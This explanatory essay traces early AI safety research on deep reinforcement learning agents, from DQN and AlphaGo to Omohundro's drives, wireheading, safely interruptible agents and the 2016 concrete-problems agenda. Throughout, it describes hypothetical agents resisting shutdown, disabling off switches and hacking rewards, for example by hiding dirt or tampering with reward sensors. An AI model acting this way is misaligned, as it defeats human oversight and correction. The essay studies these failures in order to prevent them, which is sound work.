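# Deep reinforcement learning agents as the first neural networks studied by AI safety researchers

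## Reinforcement learning, language models and the safety researchers of 2015

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. A rule scores each action the system takes, and training changes the system to make its total score over time as high as possible. In deep RL, a neural network picks the actions or estimates how good they are. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts.

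AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems, especially those more advanced than today's. Between about 2015 and 2019, safety researchers began experimenting on neural networks, mostly deep reinforcement learning agents that played video games, controlled simulated robots or navigated small grids. Language models, which learn by predicting text, became central to the field only later.

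### The reinforcement learning loop

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) brought deep RL to wide notice. Researchers at DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, trained agents on games for the Atari 2600, a home console that was popular around 1980. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, here an image of the screen, and selects an action from the legal joystick moves. The game then produces a new image and a reward, which is the change in the score. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. Nobody shows the agent a correct move, and a reward may arrive thousands of time steps after the action that earned it.

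Since rewards are spread over time, the agent needs one quantity to maximize. The usual choice is the discounted return:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step of the game, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) used a simple reward rule for several small test environments. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 50 for entering the goal cell, which ends the episode. If an agent starts in a corridor three moves from the goal and walks straight there, its rewards are −1, −1 and 49. With $\gamma$ set to 0.9, the formula gives a return of −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 49 = 37.79. If the agent first bumps twice into the wall behind it, it needs five moves,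 and the return falls to 28.71. Training should therefore push the agent towards walking straight.

Mnih and colleagues used a version of Q-learning, an older algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each situation. The value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest expected return the agent can still get after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. It obeys the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

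In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, $s'$. Stepping forward is worth 49 when the agent is one cell from the goal, −1 + 0.9 × 49 = 43.1 when it is two cells away, and −1 + 0.9 × 43.1 = 37.79 when it is three cells away, the same figure as before. Information about the reward spreads backwards from the goal, one cell at a time.

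A programmer can keep these values in a table for a corridor, but Atari games have far too many possible screens for that, so a neural network estimates the values instead. It takes the screen as input and outputs one estimated value per action. Suppose that, two cells from the goal, the network's estimate for stepping forward is 10, while its estimate for the next cell is already the correct 49. The target is then 43.1 and the error is 33.1, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the square of that error. The agent repeats this over millions of steps, mostly choosing the action with the highest estimate but sometimes a random one to keep exploring.

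The procedure can easily go wrong because the targets depend on the network's own estimates and therefore change as it learns. The data shift too, since an agent that favors moving left will mostly collect experience from the left of the screen. Mnih and colleagues dealt with this by storing the most recent million frames of experience and training on random samples of them. They took this technique, called experience replay, from earlier work.

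### Learning from labels and from text

Supervised learning has no such loop. A person pairs each input with the right answer, such as a photograph with the word "cat", and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the answers. An image classifier does not act on anything, so its label for one photograph does not change the next. Leike and colleagues credit two labeled collections, MNIST's handwritten digits and ImageNet's photographs, with much of the progress in supervised learning.

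In self-supervised learning the data supply the answers. A language model reads part of a text and predicts what comes next, and since the text itself contains the next word, nobody has to label anything. Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, wrote the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

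Training raises the probability that the network assigns to the words that people actually wrote.

A language model doesn't act on anything during this training either, but when it is used, its output affects what it reads next. Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, gave their network the true text during training, but when it generated a reply, they fed each word it produced back in as input for the next one. Its training did not reward it for where a conversation ended up. An RL agent, by contrast, is trained entirely on the consequences of its actions, since each action changes both what the agent sees next and what reward it can still get.

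### What worked between 2013 and 2016

Combining neural networks with RL was an old idea with a poor reputation. Two decades before the Atari work, a program called TD-Gammon had learned backgammon by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and Mnih and colleagues recall that many believed the method suited only backgammon, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore. Researchers had also shown that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, with its estimates growing without limit instead of settling. Most of the field therefore kept to simpler functions and hand-designed features.

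The 2013 paper changed that. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, it came one year after the success of AlexNet, which had convinced many researchers that deep learning worked for images. Mnih and colleagues trained their system, a deep Q-network (DQN), on seven games with the same architecture and settings for each. The only information it received about each game was the screen, the score, the possible actions and when the game ended. It beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three.

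A larger version followed in the journal *Nature* in February 2015. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that DQN outperformed previous machine learning methods in 43 of 49 games, and that in more than half of the games it played at over 75 percent of the level of a professional human tester. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball would knock out bricks from behind. *From Pixels to Actions* described the work as the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent". That was generous, since the system trained for each game separately, and a few Atari games long remained difficult for such systems to play well. But the same method had worked without retuning on boxing, car racing and shooting games, which no earlier method could match.

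The next game was Go, a board game with too many possible positions to search exhaustively. DeepMind's program AlphaGo combined a search through possible moves with two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to estimate the winner from a position. According to *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), the developers first used supervised learning to train the move network on 30 million moves from human expert games, until it predicted the human move 57 percent of the time. The previous record was 44 percent. Because imitating humans would not be enough to beat the best players, they then had the networks play thousands of games against each other and improved them by RL. In October 2015 AlphaGo defeated the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, a win that experts had expected to be at least ten years away. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, whom DeepMind regarded as the best player of the past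 decade, by four games to one. Tens of millions of people in China watched the live streams.

In the announcement, Google repeated that DeepMind's founders had set it up in 2010 to create general-purpose AI that can learn on its own. Google also conceded that a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities was still a long way off.

Text models made a much weaker impression. Vinyals and Le trained two networks to predict what comes next in a conversation, one on chat logs from a computer helpdesk and the other on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. The helpdesk model could sometimes walk a user through a login problem. The subtitle model answered correctly that a cat has four legs, but said a spider has three and a centipede eight. Asked for ten minus two, it replied seventy-two. It answered that it was a lawyer when asked about its job and a doctor when asked what it did.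 Vinyals and Le were nonetheless encouraged that such a simple method could recall facts at all, but they doubted it could solve dialogue, because people converse to exchange information over a longer run and the training objective covered only the next step.

A few months later, Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, set a new state of the art. Language modelers measure progress by perplexity. A perplexity of 30 means that a model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely words. On a standard collection of about 0.8 billion words, their best single model lowered perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0. It had about one billion weights and took three weeks to train on 32 graphics processors. A combination of several models produced fluent sentences in the style of news reports, one of which included the words "coffee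 and cacao products can do no harm on the body".

Readers at the time tended to overlook some of what that paper contained. Jozefowicz and colleagues observed that larger networks did better and that the web offered vast amounts of text, and they considered language modeling crucial for machines to understand language. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, was amazed at what a network could write one character at a time. But a fluent sentence about cacao seemed less impressive than AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol.

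The laboratories' plans followed the same order of priorities. In June 2016 OpenAI, then half a year old, published its technical goals and proposed to measure progress by how well an agent achieves its user's intended goal in a wide range of environments. It also wanted to build a household robot and to solve a wide variety of games with a single agent. Its language goal was also to build an agent, one that could carry out a complex task after hearing it described. OpenAI wrote that there were no promising algorithms yet for holding a conversation.

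### The people who worried about advanced AI

The safety community was tiny when these results came out. The best count is in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which covers organizations that explicitly worked to reduce the risk that AI far more capable than people destroys humanity or its prospects. In 2014, two institutions did nearly all of this work and together spent $1.75 million. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, mostly studied broad strategic questions. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared that year and drew many people into the subject. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, did mathematical research and placed little emphasis on deep learning.

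AI Impacts estimated spending at about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. Part of the growth came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit whose *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers, mostly for work that began the following year. Some of this money went to topics other than superintelligence. Vanian (2016), reporting in *Fortune* on what appears to be the same program, described its concerns as more mundane, such as who is at fault when a self-driving car runs a red light.

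OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Its funders committed $1 billion, though OpenAI (2015) expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. Safety was part of its stated purpose from the start. In its founding statement, which Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced*, the company hoped AI would spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's own page omits the word "safely". The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, belongs to the same wave but did not open until 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

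Spending figures overstate how many people in industry did this work. AI Impacts assumed a cost of about $300,000 per researcher at the companies, so a researcher who left a lightly funded post at a non-profit for OpenAI would add roughly ten times as much to the spending total, without necessarily doing any more research. Headcounts are a better measure, though they rest on conversations and anecdote. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three to four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just joined, and OpenAI and Google Brain probably had between half a position and one and a half. In such a small field, the preferences of a few people could decide what almost everyone studied. The newcomers worked at the companies that were making deep RL well known, next to colleagues who had the code, the computers and the expertise.

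### Two claims about the choice

Two claims about this period have circulated since, and they need separate treatment because either could be true without the other.

One question is why safety researchers turned to RL. They may have chosen it because it fitted a theory they already held. Much early writing on AI risk pictured a future AI as a utility maximizer, an idealized agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value under a fixed ranking of outcomes. An RL agent, which is trained to maximize a single number, resembles a simple version of that agent. Or they may have chosen RL because of its results, and would have studied whatever technique seemed most likely to lead to general AI. Evidence for either explanation would come from the reasons researchers gave at the time, and from whether they chose RL even for problems where another kind of network would have served.

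The other claim is that years of work on game-playing agents delayed research on self-supervised language models, which eventually produced the most capable systems. This is true only if the text models of the day offered something worth studying and RL researchers were able and willing to study them instead. The more of what those researchers learned from RL agents later carried over to language models, the less the work on games would have set research back.

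## Utility maximizers in theory and the first formal results, up to 2016

Before safety researchers ran any experiments on neural networks, they reasoned about the utility maximizer, an idea from economics. Its utility function $U$ gives each possible outcome a number, and the expected utility of an action weights those numbers by their probabilities:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Suppose a chess robot's utility is the number of games it will win. If it lets its operator switch it off, it wins no more games. If it tries to disable the switch, it has a 90 percent chance of winning 1,000 more games, so its expected number of wins is 900. The robot therefore tries to disable the switch, even though its utility function contains nothing about survival.

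The chess robot example comes from Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference presentation, listed them: such a system would improve itself, protect its goals from change, resist being turned off and acquire resources. His argument covered any system that took the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whether it was built from neural nets or theorem provers.

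Omohundro used the expected utility theorem to explain why such a system would come to maximize a utility function. According to the theorem, an agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources and gain nothing by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay a dollar for each move it prefers. Starting in Chicago, it pays to go to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, where it is three dollars poorer. Omohundro thought a self-improving AI would search itself for all such weaknesses, whereas markets and evolution remove only those that rivals exploit.

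In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so even a very intelligent one could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents would pursue them. For example, an agent that places no value on its own survival would still have a reason to survive so that it can work on its goal later. Bostrom disliked the word "drive", pointing out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return even though filing one serves most people's aims. He also allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals to make a promise credible. According to Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, Bostrom's 2014 book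 took instrumental convergence as a reason to expect existential catastrophe by default if anyone creates a superintelligence.

### AIXI and the return as a utility

Omohundro and Bostrom did not tie their arguments to any learning algorithm. Marcus Hutter had already described an ideal agent that learns, called AIXI, in a 2005 book. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, call it a universal reinforcement learning agent. AIXI does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could produce and picks the policy with the highest weighted average return:

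$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, and $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $\nu$. An environment whose program is ten bits shorter than another's starts with 1,024 times the weight. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, so environments that predicted the observations badly lose weight. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists were writing about this idealized RL agent years before DeepMind's Atari results.

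Any RL agent that maximizes expected return can be written as a utility maximizer. Let a history $h = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots$ be the full record of the agent's actions and observations. Orseau and Armstrong read the reward off each observation, so $r_t = r(o_t)$. The discounted return then depends on the history alone and can serve as its utility:

$$U(h) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, r(o_t)$$

In an environment $\mu$, a policy $\pi$ gives every history a probability. Its expected return is therefore

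$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, U(h)$$

which is the expected utility formula with a policy in place of a single action. In the corridor example, the returns of 37.79 for the direct walk and 28.71 for the walk with two bumps become the utilities of two histories. A policy that produces each half the time has an expected utility of 33.25, and one that always walks straight does better.

Researchers still rely on this correspondence. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes it as standard in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behavior. The paper objects that a single number does not show that people value some things only because they lead to others.

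### Where reward and utility come apart

The derivation works because its utility function ranks histories of observations. But people usually want something to be true of the world, and observations can be misleading about whether it is. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a system that should put a sandwich in a room. A camera and a scale check the result, and a person presses a reward button. If delivering a real sandwich earns the reward 90 percent of the time, while a printed photograph and a rock of the right weight earn it 99 percent of the time, an agent that maximizes reward chooses the photograph and rock. An agent whose utility is 1 only if there is a sandwich in the room gives them no value.

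Two 2011 papers, one by Daniel Dewey and one by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, made this argument mathematically. According to Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Dewey argued that agents would modify their environments to maximize the function they had been given without doing what their designers intended. Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent program its own observations. An agent whose utility is determined by its observations does best by entering the box. Safety writers call this wireheading, after rats that ignored food and sex to stimulate their own pleasure centers through an implanted wire. Omohundro had noticed the same risk in his chess robot. If its goal is to raise the number in the register that counts its wins, it can change that number without winning.

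Dewey proposed that the agent judge each predicted future by its current utility function instead of by the reward it expects to receive. An agent whose utility function values sandwiches would reject a plan to seize the reward button if the predicted future contained no sandwich. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that an advanced RL agent keeps working against each measure meant to prevent wireheading, and that Dewey's design removes the problem. Hibbard similarly proposed computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of from its raw observations.

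The difficulty is then supplying the utility function. Dewey let the agent start with several candidate functions and learn which was right. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) used the reward as evidence about the true utility function. Taylor and colleagues counted this as progress, but noted that someone still had to choose how to represent the world and a reasonable set of starting candidates. *Embedded Agency* adds that an agent that correctly locates value in human preferences might change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. It also notes that some authors count Dewey's agent as a kind of RL agent, so the disagreement is partly about words. The practical difference is whether an agent evaluates a plan by the signal it expects to receive or by the state of the world it expects.

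Alex Turner raised a different objection in 2022, in his essay "Reward is not the optimization target". AIXI calculates future rewards and chooses its actions by them. A trained network need not do anything of the kind. In a simple policy-gradient method, which trains the policy directly, the weights $\theta$ change after an episode with return $R$ roughly as follows:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

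Here $\alpha$ is a small step size. The return determines how strongly training reinforces the actions the agent just took, but the finished network may contain no representation of reward. An agent trained in the corridor could learn a habit of walking forward and keep it after someone moves the goal. This objection applies less to DeepMind's Atari agent, which did choose actions by their estimated future reward. A more capable network that understood its own training might also pursue reward deliberately. Turner's argument doesn't rule that out, but it means that researchers have to look for such a goal in the trained network instead of inferring it from the reward function.

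The theorem behind Omohundro's argument is also weaker than it looks. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that almost any behavior maximizes some utility function if the function may range over whole histories. For any fixed rule for choosing actions, let $U(h)$ be 1 if every action in the history $h$ follows the rule and 0 otherwise. Anything that follows the rule then maximizes $U$ perfectly, including a robot that only twitches. Such a robot has no reason to seize resources, so maximizing a utility function cannot be dangerous in itself.

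The best reply is that the worrying agents have a narrower kind of preference, about how the world turns out over a long period. Omohundro's argument did not need the theorem, because it began with systems that act to accomplish a goal. Developers also have reasons to build such systems, because they are useful. But this reply replaces a mathematical claim with a prediction about what people will build and what training will produce. The prediction has some support for RL agents, because designers usually reward them for results, such as scoring points or reaching a goal, rather than for merely following a rule.

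### Safely interruptible agents

Orseau, at Google DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong, at the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, asked whether one of Omohundro's drives had to appear in actual learning algorithms. Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. The rewards are correct, since outdoor work is more important. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The average reward for an outdoor job falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. Deleting the interrupted episodes from its experience can introduce another bias.

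Armstrong had earlier proposed paying the agent compensation for the reward it lost. He and Orseau instead treated an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior. An interruption scheme has three parts: a function $I(h)$ that determines whether to interrupt after history $h$, a policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ that the agent must follow when interrupted, such as stopping, and a number $\theta_t$ between 0 and 1. The agent's actual behavior is a mixture:

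$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(h)\big)\, \pi(a \mid h)$$

The number $\theta_t$ is the chance that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button. It has to stay below 1 during learning, because an agent that always stopped at the same place might never find out what lies beyond it, but it must approach 1 in the long run.

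The agent's own policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every $I$ and every $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, some sequence of $\theta_t$ approaching 1 gives

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ V^{\pi^*}_\mu(h_t) - V^{\pi}_\mu(h_t) \right] = 0$$

where $h_t$ is a history that includes the interruptions and $\pi^*$ is the best policy in a world without them. In plain terms, if the interruptions stopped at some late point, the agent would go on to act almost as well as an agent that had never been interrupted. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the average gap over time shrinks to zero.

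An agent that takes interruptions into account fails this test. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with an example that has two states and $\gamma = 0.5$. In the first state, action $b$ earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there. Action $a$ earns 1 and leads to the second state, where $a$ earns 1 again but an interruption forces an action worth 0. Without interruptions, always taking $a$ is worth 2. If the agent obeys at least half of the interruptions, that value drops below 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 it gets by always taking $b$. The agent therefore stays in the first state, where it is never interrupted again, and its value remains 0.2 below that of the best policy forever.

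Q-learning, the algorithm behind the Atari agent, avoids this because of how it calculates its targets. A related algorithm called Sarsa does not:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

Suppose the warehouse robot has gone outside, where it values carrying a box at 1 and shutting down at 0, and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. Q-learning uses the best next action whether or not the robot got to take it, so the target for going outside is 0.9 on both wet and dry days. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took, so its target is 0.9 on dry days and 0 on wet ones. If half the days are wet, the average is 0.45, and the robot becomes averse to going outside. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with Safe-Sarsa, which replaces the forced action in the target with one drawn from the robot's own policy. They prove that Q-learning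 and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not.

The proofs rest on strong assumptions. There must be finitely many states, and the next state may depend only on the current state and action. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out a robot that can break itself by driving off a cliff. The proofs also assume that the agent stores its values in a table, so they do not cover Q-learning with neural networks. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether methods that train a policy directly could easily be made safely interruptible.

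They also addressed the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. AIXI explores too little to be sure of learning the best behavior, so they used another ideal agent, which follows the first model on a fixed list that fits its experience so far and regularly explores at random. With small changes, this agent is safely interruptible in the weaker sense in every deterministic environment that a program can produce. The schedule in the proof is $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\log(t+1)$, which reaches 0.9 after about 22,000 steps and 0.99 after about $3 \times 10^{43}$. Whether a faster schedule would work was an open question.

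This result is only a narrow reply to Omohundro, who assumed an agent that foresees being switched off and counts it as a loss. Orseau and Armstrong's agents learn to act as if nobody will interrupt them again, so they see no loss to avoid. They are a counterexample to the claim that every capable agent must resist shutdown, but only because they ignore the fact that they may be interrupted again. Ignoring this also makes them bad at preparing for a planned shutdown, for instance by finishing a delicate job before 2 a.m. Orseau and Armstrong thought that scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, treated interruptibility as one part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building agents that let people correct them. Later researchers tested interruption in gridworlds and studied an off-switch game in which the agent is unsure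 what people want.

### MIRI's agenda for machine learning

MIRI had mostly worked on problems that did not depend on how anyone would build an advanced AI. Its earlier *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* focused on problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face, since nobody had a working design to study. In 2016, some MIRI researchers started instead from the assumption that future AI systems might be substantially similar to the machine learning systems of the time. This is the first assumption in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the slides for an August workshop (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016).

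Their agenda had appeared in July, with eight research topics. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), the first three concerned systems that act on their users' short-term preferences instead of pursuing long-term goals of their own. Such a system should notice when its training data do not settle a question, imitate people reliably on difficult tasks, and act in ways that a human overseer can assess. The other five topics were goals defined by the state of the world instead of sensor readings, cautious concepts that leave out strange cases, limits on side effects, ways to make a system try less hard, and removing the incentives that Omohundro had described.

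Several of these problems had little to do with RL. Taylor and colleagues illustrated the first with a well-known parable about a network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but had only learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. For the problem of imitation, they imagined training a network on a person's earlier answers so that it could answer questions in ordinary language as that person would. A second network would try to tell the imitated answers from the person's own. They warned that if the second network could judge grammar but not content, the first would learn only to write grammatical answers. The proposal was close to the conversation models that Vinyals and Le had trained a year before, but Taylor and colleagues wanted a guarantee that the answers would be good.

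RL supplied the clearest cases of a system finding a loophole. Taylor and colleagues described an agent that discovers a glitch in a video game and exploits it for points, and noted that a more capable agent would be better at finding such glitches. They proposed building Atari-like games with deliberate bugs to test whether a method could score well without exploiting them. One candidate was Taylor's "quantilizer", which ranks the possible actions and picks at random from, say, the top 1 percent. This makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it would be if the agent chose at random from the full set, so the expected harm is also at most 100 times as great. The bound is useful only if random choices from the full set are already very safe, and Taylor and colleagues did not know how to define a set that was both safe and likely to contain a solution.

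The agenda reported no experiments. It sought guarantees that would hold for systems far more capable than any in existence, such as a guarantee that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. It treated methods as unsatisfactory if they worked on current systems but would predictably fail on later ones. It described its topics as broader and less explored than those in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which a group led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain had published a month earlier.

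## The 2016 agenda of concrete safety problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) proposed problems that researchers could test on existing machine learning systems, whereas MIRI's researchers wanted guarantees for systems that nobody had built yet. Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain wrote the paper with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. They thought that talk of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative, and that researchers could discuss accidents productively without it.

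"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as a case where a designer had some task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it did something harmful and unexpected. The paper traces accidents to three sources. The designer may give the system the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. The designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, which creates the problem of scalable oversight. Or the objective may be right but the system still acts badly because its data or model is inadequate, which creates the problems of safe exploration and distributional shift. The paper illustrates all five problems with a fictional robot that cleans offices.

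### When the objective is wrong

A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require and the designer would not want. The cleaning robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but cannot list everything in an office that a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the environment. In symbols, it could look like this:

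$$r'_t = r_t - \beta\, d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the task, $s_t$ is the current state of the office, $b_t$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures the distance between the two states, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for finishing. A route through the vase takes four steps and a route around it takes six, so without the penalty the totals are 46 and 44, and the robot breaks the vase. If the penalty for breaking the vase is more than 2 points, the robot goes around.

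The baseline is hard to choose. If it is the office's starting state, the robot has a reason to resist every change, even when someone else moves a chair. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the office with how it would look if the robot had stayed passive. The chair moves in both cases, so the robot incurs no penalty. But passivity can also do damage, for instance if the robot stops abruptly while carrying a heavy box. The distance measure is a problem too, since it might treat a spinning fan either as constant or as constantly changing.

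Another remedy was to penalize influence, so that the robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it never meant to use the water. One existing measure, called empowerment, is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions $A$ can carry about its future state $S'$:

$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Empowerment measures precision of control better than it measures harm. A button that cuts the power to a million homes has two settings, so it counts for at most one bit of empowerment. An agent with a penalty on empowerment might also smash a vase to remove its option of smashing it later. Amodei and colleagues also suggested learning a penalty across many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. As an experiment, they proposed a simple game in which an agent moves a block past vases whose positions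 change each time, without anyone telling it to avoid them.

Reward hacking means collecting reward in a way that defeats its purpose. If the cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans, it can make more messes. If a designer notices that cleaner offices use more bleach and rewards the robot for using bleach, the robot could pour it down the drain. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Feedback can make a poor measure worse. If a website shows popular advertisements in larger type, they attract more clicks and become more popular still. An agent might even tamper with the device that computes its reward, a problem known as wireheading that Omohundro and others had discussed.

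Amodei and colleagues listed ten preliminary remedies. A second system could search for situations that the agent rates highly and a person rates poorly. The agent could lose reward for planning to overwrite its reward function, an idea close to Dewey's. A cap on reward would discourage the agent from gambling on a tiny chance of an enormous reward, but would not stop the robot from closing its eyes. Designers could also plant weaknesses as trip wires and stop any agent that exploited one. They wanted to run experiments in environments where a delusion box arises naturally, such as a physics simulation where an agent can bend the light around its own sensors. A good method would still achieve the goal outside the box.

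### When checking is expensive

The cleaning robot should throw away candy wrappers but keep a stray cellphone. It could ask people whether they have lost anything, though not about every object. The real objective might be how happy the user would be with the office after inspecting it for hours. During training, the designer has to rely on a quicker measure, such as visible dirt, and a robot trained only on that may sweep the dirt under a rug.

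Amodei and colleagues framed scalable oversight as semi-supervised RL, which Christiano had already sketched in an informal essay. The agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes, but its score depends on all of them. One approach is to train a model on the episodes with known rewards and use it to estimate the rest, giving less weight to uncertain estimates. A cleaning robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts a full evaluation, and that visible dirt predicts the answer. Hiding dirt would make these easier signals less reliable, so an agent that needs them to estimate its reward has some reason not to do it.

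"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested starting with a very easy task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and showing the agent its reward in a random 10 percent of episodes. This would test whether the agent learned nearly as fast as it did when it saw the reward in every episode. Atari games would come next, followed by tasks in which a person supplied the rewards directly.

### When learning goes wrong

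An agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn what they do. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. An Atari agent that explores at random loses a few points at worst. But if one in ten of a robot's actions is disastrous and it picks an action at random on 5 percent of its steps, each step carries a 0.5 percent risk from exploration alone. The chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 steps is then over 99 percent.

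Engineers usually program an override for the dangers they foresee, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it flies too low. Amodei and colleagues doubted that this would work for an agent running a power grid, where too many things can go wrong. They reviewed several alternatives, including learning from human demonstrations, exploring in simulation, and staying in states from which the agent can recover. Safe exploration was arguably the best studied of the five problems, though researchers had yet to test several of the methods with deep networks. Amodei and colleagues suggested testing agents in a set of small environments with very different dangers, so that an agent could not succeed by learning to avoid only one kind. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) provided environments for measuring progress on this problem.

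Distributional shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. A robot that learned on factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap. Amodei and colleagues worried most about systems that are confident when they are wrong, which some of them had seen while training speech recognizers. One remedy gives each training example $x$ the weight

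$$w(x) = \frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of inputs in training and $p^*$ the distribution in use. Say that 90 percent of the training recordings are quiet and 10 percent noisy, while users' recordings divide equally. If the recognizer errs on 5 percent of quiet recordings and 40 percent of noisy ones, its error on the training mixture is 8.5 percent. Weighting the quiet recordings by 0.56 and the noisy ones by 5 gives 22.5 percent, which is what users would experience.

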